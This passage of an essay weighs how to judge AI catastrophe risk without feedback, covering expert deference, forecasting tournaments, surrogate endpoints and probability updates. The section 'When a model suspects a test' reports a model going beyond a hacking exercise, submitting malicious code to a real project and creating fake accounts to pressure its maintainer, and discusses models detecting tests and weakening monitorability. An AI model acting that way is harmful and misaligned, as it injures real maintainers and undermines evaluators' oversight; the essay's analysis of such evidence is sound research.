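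Barak accepts that people might explain away each failure and end up in a very bad place, though he would call that missing many chances rather than having only one. Christiano argues that a company whose bridges collapse will soon lose its customers, but a company can sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment, so nothing may force it to solve the problem until it is too late. He expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions, because feedback will not correct them in time.

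Another commenter on Barak's essay would be more hopeful if developers first reduced the failures of existing models almost to zero. This is reasonable, because the gradualist reply predicts that people will learn from early failures, and we can already check whether developers are doing so.

### An 11% chance

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), AI safety researcher and novelist Max Harms tries to estimate the probability that trial and error would work. Harms imagines extremely cautious developers who start with an AI of roughly human ability. They have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction, and they try to improve it step by step.

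He guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception a 50% chance and confusion about what to aim for a 70% chance. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms describes this as thinking aloud, and the answer depends on the three problems being independent. If the same projects tended to suffer from all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30%. He and Wentworth agree that the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can be sure it would fail.

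Much of that disagreement is about what behaviour can show. Harms points out that teachers cannot see a student's understanding directly, but can reasonably conclude that the student knows algebra if he keeps solving harder equations alone. Wentworth replies that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected. He argues that they should ignore the result, because they may not even know whether it should make them more or less confident. This advice is hard to apply consistently, because the software companies and leaded petrol in his own argument are also indirect evidence about AI.

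Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have raised the same uncertainty. According to Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: what will happen before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Clara Collier argues in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* that such details matter because slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for substantially different research and policies. For example, if the danger arrives in one jump, years of studying weaker systems may be of little use.

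### When a model suspects a test

The shopkeeper could get better evidence by sending her clerk out with a million pounds in forged notes, provided he thought they were real. AI developers run a similar test when they put a model in a simulated situation where it could cause harm, and this test also depends on the model not noticing that the situation is simulated.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a serious accident during a hacking exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.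 In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

AISI researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often concluded, as it had in July, that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

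Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By analogy, a clerk who stole forged notes might say he had known they were fake, but that would be a poor excuse if he had told someone else they were real, and a worse one if he had once stolen real money on the same grounds.

Suspicion weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more. Suppose a patient thief would steal half the bags he believed were real but return every bag he suspected was a test. If he never suspected anything, ten returned bags would favour honesty by about 1,000 to 1. If he suspected 95% of the bags, ten returned bags would favour honesty by only about 1.3 to 1, and the shopkeeper would need about 270 returned bags to reach 1,000 to 1. If every test bag had the same obvious flaw, no number of returned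 bags would help.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replays. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. The accident was the kind of survivable warning that gradualists expect, and AISI responded by tightening its security. It is much less clear whether developers have corrected the models' behaviour.

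Testers learn about a model's suspicions partly by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, and such checks may become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A test can still be informative when an AI model often suspects it is being tested. If the model is just as suspicious in real use, it will behave the same way in both settings, and developers can learn a lot from the test. The test is misleading only if the model can tell the difference. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) checked for this directly and found that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish its testing system's records from records of real use. More capable models might still find differences that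 these models missed.

### Why survival is weak evidence

Quiet years say little about any rare disaster, and even less about one that would leave nobody to record it. In a 2010 paper, *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people will tend to underestimate such risks if they rely on the historical record. ("Anthropic" here refers to the effect of observers' own existence on what they can observe, and has nothing to do with the company.)

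Suppose 1,000 planets each face a 1% chance of extinction every year, and another 1,000 face a 0.1% chance. After 300 years, about 49 of the first group and 741 of the second will still have inhabitants. None of these planets will have an extinction in its past, so the inhabitants of the 49 dangerous ones may conclude that they are safe, with no evidence in their history that they are wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how much the survivors can learn from being alive. Some would say survivors should think it much more likely that they live on a safer planet, because there are 15 times as many of those left. Others reply that nobody could have observed their own extinction, so a clean record should not reassure anyone. For asteroids, scientists can partly avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon, which record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth would have survived them.

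AI has no comparable record. Even on the more comforting view, the years since people began building AI would be weak evidence, because no system in that time has been able to overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Barak would both have expected humanity to survive those years, so its survival supports neither of them.

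## Whether missing feedback weakens experts and dissenters equally

If humanity's survival so far supports neither Yudkowsky nor Barak, someone who disagrees with AI specialists about catastrophe may ask why they should defer to them at all. Their argument would go like this:

1. Experts deserve deference on a question only if feedback has made them good at answering it.
2. Nobody has had feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
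3. So the experts have earned no authority on that question, and dissenters need not give the experts' view more weight than their own.

This symmetry argument assumes that experts and dissenters are equally unqualified. It also reverses the principle that people need quick tests of their own judgment before trusting it over experts', because it makes the lack of a test a reason to defer less.

The first premise fits what Kahneman and Klein found about intuition, which is reliable only when people have had a chance to learn a predictable environment. But experts don't rely only on intuition. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who know many of the true answers in a field, from experts in a weak sense, who know the evidence and what others have made of it. Two historians who have read every surviving document about a murder may still name different killers.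 At most one of them is right, but both can rule out the suspects who were abroad that night, so someone who has read nothing should listen to either of them before guessing.

The second premise holds for the question as a whole but not for every part of it. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how training shapes a system's behaviour and how well tests reveal its faults, and AI researchers get results on both every day. It also depends on how a system far more capable than any human would behave, and nobody has had any results on that.

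Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if experts and dissenters ended up equally unreliable.

### Two forecasters and an island

Suppose a professional's temperature forecasts are typically off by 1 degree and an amateur's by 3 degrees. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best way to combine the forecasts is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error:

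professional's weight = (1/1²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/3²) = 0.9

The professional gets 90% of the weight and the amateur 10%. Now someone asks them both about a remote island with no weather station. Each has to guess how the island differs from places they know, which adds an error of typically 5 degrees, unrelated to the other's. Unrelated errors combine by adding their squares, so the variances rise to 1 + 25 = 26 and 9 + 25 = 34:

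professional's weight = (1/26) ÷ (1/26 + 1/34) ≈ 0.57

The split is now about 57 to 43, so the symmetry argument is nearly right about how to divide the weight. But the amateur's forecast deserves more weight only because the professional's got worse faster. The amateur's typical error has almost doubled, to 5.8 degrees, and even the best combination of the two forecasts is now off by 3.8 degrees instead of 0.9, so he should be much less sure of his own forecast than before.

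The result also depends on what kind of error the island adds.

| Error added by the island | Professional's weight | Amateur's weight | Typical error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 5 for each, unrelated | 57% | 43% | 3.8 |
| 5 for the professional, 10 for the amateur | 81% | 19% | 4.6 |
| 10 for the professional, 5 for the amateur | 25% | 75% | 5.0 |
| The same error for both, typically 5 | 90% | 10% | 5.1 |

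The last row would apply if both forecasters used the same map and it showed the island's mountains at the wrong height. The map would mislead them equally, so the professional's lead over the amateur would not change. The combined forecast would still be poor, because averaging can't remove an error that both forecasters share.

Forecasts about AI probably contain both shared and individual error. If the outcome depends on accidents that nobody can foresee, everyone will miss them. But people who all made the same mistake would tend to agree, and opinions about AI catastrophe differ enormously, so much of the error must be individual. Nobody can measure how large anyone's error is, so the model can't supply real weights for this dispute.

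### What 25 years did to expertise

Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasters provides some evidence on how quickly experts lose their advantage. In 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and he could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for two subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders.

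| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average squared error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average squared error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| False alarms among specialists' forecasts above 50% | 23% | 24% |
| False alarms among generalists' forecasts above 50% | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists and the generalists were both well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution, meaning they were better at picking out the countries that would go on to test a bomb. The border specialists had no advantage over the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues think a plausible reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable theory of when countries break up.

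AI catastrophe resembles both subjects. AI specialists may keep some of their advantage in judging how the systems work, but they have less claim to an advantage in predicting how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system.

The researchers also compared ways of pooling the forecasts. For 5 and 10 years ahead, the best method assumed that different forecasters knew different things. For 25 years ahead, a simple average did slightly better, perhaps because most of the disagreement at that range was noise. In the island model, too, the best weights move closer to equal when each forecaster's guesswork far outweighs what they know.

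The study is small, and its questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Only 15 forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, they spent about a minute on each country, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Better evidence is scarce because, as the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy points out, most older long-range forecasts are too vague to score.

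The study also shows how much a single catastrophe could change the scores. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, even if their reasoning had been just as good.

### Who loses more

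Without feedback, experts rely mainly on colleagues to catch their mistakes. Before the professional publishes her forecast for the island, another forecaster may notice that she has forgotten a cold ocean current. The amateur works alone, and until now he has only been able to check his forecasts against the next day's weather. His guess about the island may therefore add an error of 10 degrees instead of 5, which would raise the professional's weight to 81%.

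Dissenters are also a self-selected group of outsiders. If 1,000 amateurs each guess the island's temperature, the ones who announce that the professionals are badly wrong will mostly be those whose guesses were least accurate.

But criticism helps only if the critics are more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show this. If an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a second, equally good expert checks the claim independently and agrees, the ratio rises to 16. If he repeats whatever she says, it stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if he follows her only 40% of the time, whether she is right or wrong.

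This is why the many doctors who relied on Kehoe's laboratory added so little to his opinion. If 100 professionals made independent guesses about the island, the amateur's guess would deserve less than 1% of the weight. If all 100 relied on the same map and the amateur had drawn his own, his guess would deserve 42%, almost as much as it did against one professional. The same applies to groups of dissenters, who may all have got their view from the same few essays.

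Missing feedback can also weaken experts more than dissenters if the experts have a stake in the answer. Feedback normally limits the bias that a stake creates, since even a forecaster who wants sunshine can see when it rains. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may pay mainly for analyses of drugs they expect to do well.

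People who work for AI companies stand to gain if the public thinks AI is safe enough to sell. Some of their critics have built careers on warning that it isn't. A reader who knows someone's interests can adjust for them by taking a company researcher's warning more seriously than the same researcher's reassurance.

### Checking experts from outside

Goldman thinks a novice can use five kinds of evidence to choose between experts: their interests, their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and their past record. He thinks the past record may be the best evidence.

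A novice can check someone's record of predictions without understanding the subject. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must have some special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea what it is. But nobody can build a record like this on human extinction.

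Novices could instead look at people's records on other questions. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, half-seriously suggests that investors should find economists who believed, when the view was unpopular, that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture. If sorting good ideas from bad is a general skill, people who were right about archaeology should also do well on the economy. This would weaken the symmetry argument, because people could earn some authority on AI by being right about other things. But Larrick and Feiler found that skill in one field rarely transfers to another, and a single success could easily be luck.

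Arguments are harder for a novice to judge, but Goldman thinks a debate can still help. If one expert answers all of her opponent's objections and the opponent doesn't answer hers, the first expert probably knows more. This works only if the novice can tell a good answer from one that is merely fluent. In the debate about AI, both sides have answered each other at length.

### A parallel in ethics

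Moral philosophers have argued for centuries without an agreed test of who is right. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), Sarah McGrath argued that our controversial moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge. Sherman explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014) that one of McGrath's reasons is the lack of an uncontroversial "independent check" on who gets moral questions right.

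In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath contrasts ethics with weather apps, which anyone can check by going outside. Like Nguyen, she thinks that people have to rely on their own moral judgment to decide whose moral judgment is good. Someone choosing between Yudkowsky and Barak is in much the same position if he must use his own opinion about AI to judge which of them reasons better.

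Sherman points out that if nobody can claim better moral judgment than anyone else, a person who gives everyone's opinion equal weight must, awkwardly, conclude that she is probably wrong whenever a large majority disagrees with her. For example, Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but because most people think it is wrong, he would have to become confident that it is.

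Dissenters who use the symmetry argument to deny that experts have any special authority on AI also give up their own claim to it. They would then have to follow the balance of everyone's opinion instead of the experts', which is still a form of modesty. To hold out against a large majority, they would need some reason to think that its members were less reliable or had copied one another.

People can have good reason to distrust their opponents' judgment even without an independent check. McGrath later accepted that opponents of slavery had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting the moral judgment of its defenders. They could not test the morality of slavery directly, but they knew that financial interests distort people's judgment on other subjects. *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (King 2011) goes further and argues that the main premise of her original argument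 is probably false. McGrath says in the interview that ethics differs from other fields only in degree, because unrest in a society may be some evidence that it is unjust.

### Base rates and reasoning without a test

When both forecasters become less reliable, each should rely more on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose a third estimate, the average temperature of similar islands, is typically off by 4 degrees. It should get only 5% of the weight where the forecasters have had daily feedback, but 48% on the remote island, almost as much as both forecasters combined.

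It is hard to decide which past cases are similar to AI, so people can choose different comparisons and still say that they are only following the base rate. One person might compare AI with earlier inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, while another might compare it with the arrival of humans, after which many other species died out.

*When Science Can't Help* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that it is a misuse of science to reject any claim about AI catastrophe until somebody has tested it. Missing evidence counts much against a claim only if the evidence should have turned up by now. If snake oil cured cancer, there might be a 95% chance that doctors would have noticed, so their silence divides the odds that it works by 20. If an extinct species had only a 1% chance of leaving a fossil that anyone has found, the missing fossil multiplies the odds that the species existed by 0.99, which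 hardly changes them.

His main example is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Some people say they will take it seriously once somebody has been revived. He compares them to a patient who won't get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital. They have to decide about cryonics before that evidence exists, so they have to reason as well as they can without it.

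Yudkowsky also says that science rarely goes wrong on questions that are easy to test, so careful reasoning matters most on the others. This is a good reply to people who refuse to think about AI catastrophe, but it gives them no reason to trust their own conclusions over anyone else's, since experts also have to reason without a test. The essay begins with a theory about quantum gravity and consciousness that he held at 18 and now calls stupid. He had been careful to choose a theory that made new predictions, but he still went wrong.

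### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks tried to settle their disagreement by argument. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Because nobody could score a forecast for 2100, they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what others would say.

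The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes by 2100.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The specialists and the superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

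Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence carefully. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when a forecast was too distant for them to be embarrassed if it was wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. Those people also overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

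The first of these findings is weak evidence for the explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it can overpower humanity would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The mistake about other people's views is stronger evidence, because it suggests the most worried participants had been listening mainly to one another. But superforecasters had no more feedback on the year 2100 than anyone else, so their low estimates could have drifted for the same reason.

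In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, citing hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. One suspected that team loyalty had made both groups stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to persuade may therefore be weaker evidence about the arguments than it seems.

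Other results suggest that the estimates depended on more than evidence about AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which might reflect a general outlook on danger. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its researchers thought the question format would affect tournament participants less, but nobody had tested them. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions.

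It is also unclear who the dissenters were. The superforecasters disagreed with the AI specialists, but if expertise is measured by accuracy, the specialists were the dissenters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their short-range records don't settle which group was dissenting. The experts also didn't represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. AI specialists in general are divided, as Yudkowsky and Barak show.

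Lewis's advice for such cases, which he and Habryka discussed in their debate, is to decide how relevant each class of experts is and then adopt the resulting consensus. But this leaves the most important choice to the person trying to be modest. If she gives the AI specialists 90% of the weight and the superforecasters 10%, she will put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2.7%. Reversing the weights lowers it to 0.6%.

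## When an early sign can stand in for the final outcome

Someone who can't decide how much weight to give AI specialists versus superforecasters could wait to see which group is right. Waiting until 2100 would take too long to be useful, but both groups also have expectations about the next few years. An intermediate prediction is a forecast of something people can check soon, made because the forecaster thinks it bears on a later outcome. If the worried group's intermediate predictions come true, that seems to be a reason to believe its long-range predictions too.

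How good a reason depends on what the other group predicted. Suppose Priya has a credence of 0.2 that AI will cause a catastrophe. She is watching for an AI system to copy itself secretly onto another company's computers. She thinks this has a 90% chance of happening by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Her odds start at 1 to 4:

odds if the sign appears = (1/4) × (0.9/0.6) = 0.375, a credence of about 0.27

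odds if it doesn't appear = (1/4) × (0.1/0.4) = 0.0625, a credence of about 0.06

If the sign appears, the worried group can truthfully say it predicted this, but Priya should become only slightly more worried, because the sign was likely anyway. If it doesn't appear, she should change her view much more. An early sign is evidence about a later outcome only to the extent that the rival views give the sign different probabilities.

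Priya thinks the sign has a 66% chance of appearing before 2030. If she weights her two possible future credences by their probabilities, the average is exactly 0.2, which is her current credence. So she can't expect finding out whether the sign appears to make her more worried on average. If she feels sure the next few years will make her more worried, she should be more worried already.

Finding the 90% and the 60% is the hard part. For a blood test, researchers can get such figures by testing people whose illness they can confirm another way. Early signs also have a long history of misleading people in medicine.

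### Prentice's condition

A trial may take many years to show whether a treatment helps patients live longer. Researchers therefore often measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour, and call it a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a measure deserves this name only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the final outcome. In practice, this requires two things:

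risk of death, given the surrogate ≠ risk of death overall

risk of death, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of death, given the surrogate alone

The first line means that the surrogate must help to predict death, which many measures do. The second, which is much harder to satisfy, means that once a doctor knows how a patient's surrogate has changed, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. If the treatment also affects survival in some other way, the surrogate can't replace the final outcome.

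A car's fuel gauge predicts how far the car will go. But pushing the needle to "full" won't make the car go any further, however accurate the gauge has been.

A surrogate may therefore work for one comparison and fail for another. Prentice thought blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour size would fail if one of the cancer drugs had fatal side effects.

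Prentice also considered whether trials of breast cancer screening could count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. In one large trial, people had lowered their blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but deaths from heart disease had not fallen as expected.

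The same condition matters for signs of danger in AI. Suppose models that write about deceiving their developers are more dangerous than models that don't. If a developer trains a model until it stops writing about deception, the training may have removed the motive, or it may only have taught the model not to mention it. The sign was useful for comparing models before that training, but it can't show by itself whether the training made this model safer.

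### The heart drugs that worked

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors thought these could trigger a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

The researchers first tried up to three drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and a drug had worked for 75% of them. Only those patients could enter the main comparison, in which the researchers randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. The trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final totals for those drugs, after an average of ten months.

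| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs could suppress the extra beats in all of these patients, yet they more than doubled the death rate. Most of the additional deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

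Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the extra deaths, and the researchers did not know how the drugs were causing them. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have lost between one and two of them in ten months, instead of perhaps one, and could not have noticed the difference.

Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the standard account uses it to show that statistics are a better guide to treatment than reasoning about how the body works. The philosopher Bennett Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests had badly distorted the evidence, so the case can't support such a general conclusion. If he is right, better reasoning about the heart might have prevented the mistake. But the doctors still made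 it with a plausible explanation for why the drugs should help and an improving early sign.

Doctors may since have relied too heavily on CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's use, argues that they wrongly extended the result to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not included. Even when a trial measures deaths directly, its result is a less reliable guide to patients unlike those in the trial.

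### Six quarters instead of nine years

Economists have a similar problem with training courses, which may affect people's earnings for decades. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction of the later one. A researcher using their method would:

1. Take older records that follow people for many years, and work out how their later earnings depended on early results such as employment and pay.
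2. Use that relationship to predict the later earnings of everyone in a new experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who took the course with the average for people who didn't.

In a very simple version, suppose the older records show that people who had a job after 18 months were earning £8,000 a year more by the ninth year than people who didn't. If the new course raises the share of people with a job after 18 months from 50% to 60%, the estimated effect on yearly earnings is:

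0.10 × £8,000 = £800

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training experiment with nine years of results. They found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment. The estimate's standard error, a measure of how much it is likely to vary by chance, was also 35% smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the method. The people who take the course must be comparable with those who don't, which random assignment can ensure. The early results must also satisfy Prentice's condition. This would fail if the course got people into temporary jobs that didn't lead to lasting work, because they would later earn less than other people who had a job at 18 months. Finally, the relationship in the older records must still hold for the people in the new experiment. If a recession has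 made early jobs less secure, the £8,000 estimate will be too high.

Online companies have had more chances than most organizations to compare early and late results. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Most of the experts thought that a change with a good short-term effect rarely has a bad long-term one, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months.

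The exceptions tend to involve particular kinds of change, such as changes to the quality of what users see. When Facebook turned off some of its measures against clickbait for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. After YouTube made trashy videos less prominent, viewing time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

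The companies know where early results mislead because someone ran longer experiments. According to Sigerson and colleagues, few platforms have enough of these to learn which early measures to trust. Data from ordinary use is a risky substitute, because heavy users tend to differ from light users in many ways. Researchers checked several methods that relied on such data against a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, and found that the methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

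### When nobody has seen the outcome

All these methods use cases in which people saw both an early sign and the final outcome to estimate how the two are related. Netflix's 95% comes from counting such cases. Nobody can count how often a particular sign preceded human extinction from AI, because it hasn't happened.

Prentice thought that researchers would usually need to understand the biology and have data on both the surrogate and the outcome. For AI catastrophe, there is no such data, so researchers have to rely mostly on reasoning about causes. CAST shows how badly such reasoning can fail, even on a question where doctors had a great deal of experience.

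People can still check parts of the argument, as chemists did when they found CFCs in the stratosphere. AI researchers can compare how models behave in tests and in ordinary use, but they can't check whether the two would be related in the same way for a system capable of overpowering humanity.

An early sign is less informative when its connection to the final outcome is in doubt. Suppose Priya decides there is only an even chance that self-copying is related to catastrophe in the way she assumed. If it isn't, she thinks the sign is 60% likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The chance of seeing the sign if a catastrophe is coming is then the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%. Her credence would rise from 0.20 to only 0.24 if the sign appeared, and fall to 0.14 if it didn't.

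### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

Because there are no past cases to count, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have asked people to estimate these probabilities. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as the population falling below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, like branches on a tree.

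The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers then calculated each question's value of information, which here means how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk. A question scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen, even if the event would sharply raise that estimate.

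The table shows four of the five highest-scoring questions in a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites. A question that scored 100% would be as informative as being told whether AI will cause extinction.

| Event | By | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement | 2030 | 3.6% |
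| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.4% |
| Best of the popular questions | Not applicable | 0.3% |

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best scores were low. Priya's original sign, which could move her credence only from 0.20 to 0.27 or 0.06, would score about 7.5%. The most informative event in the table would itself be a disaster, and might not happen until 2050.

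This method can establish what forecasters say would change their minds, but not whether an event with a high score makes extinction more likely. The scores come from eight people's quick guesses about very small probabilities, and nobody yet knows whether these people will change their minds as they expect. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the answers become known in 2030.

### How much of the gap 2030 could close

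In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that might bring the two sides together. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing and proposing questions.

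The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the danger. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the typical sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

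One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. For a typical pair, with one person from each group, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

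Two people who agree on how likely an early sign is can't expect it to bring their risk estimates closer on average, however informative each of them finds it. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think the sign has a 50% chance of appearing. If it appeared, the worried person would move to 30% and the sceptic to 1.8%. If it didn't, they would move to 10% and 0.2%. The gap between them would be either 28.2 or 9.8 percentage points, which averages to 19, the same as the gap they started with.

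The worried person and the sceptic can expect to converge only if they also disagree about how likely the early sign is. Suppose the worried person thought the sign 80% likely and the sceptic 20%. Their estimates of the final outcome might move to 22% and 3% if the sign appeared, and to 12% and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them would stay at 19 points in the first case and fall to 11.5 in the second. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

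Much of the disagreement was also about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. An uneventful 2030 would be strong evidence against some predictions about the next few decades, but only weak evidence about the year 2400.

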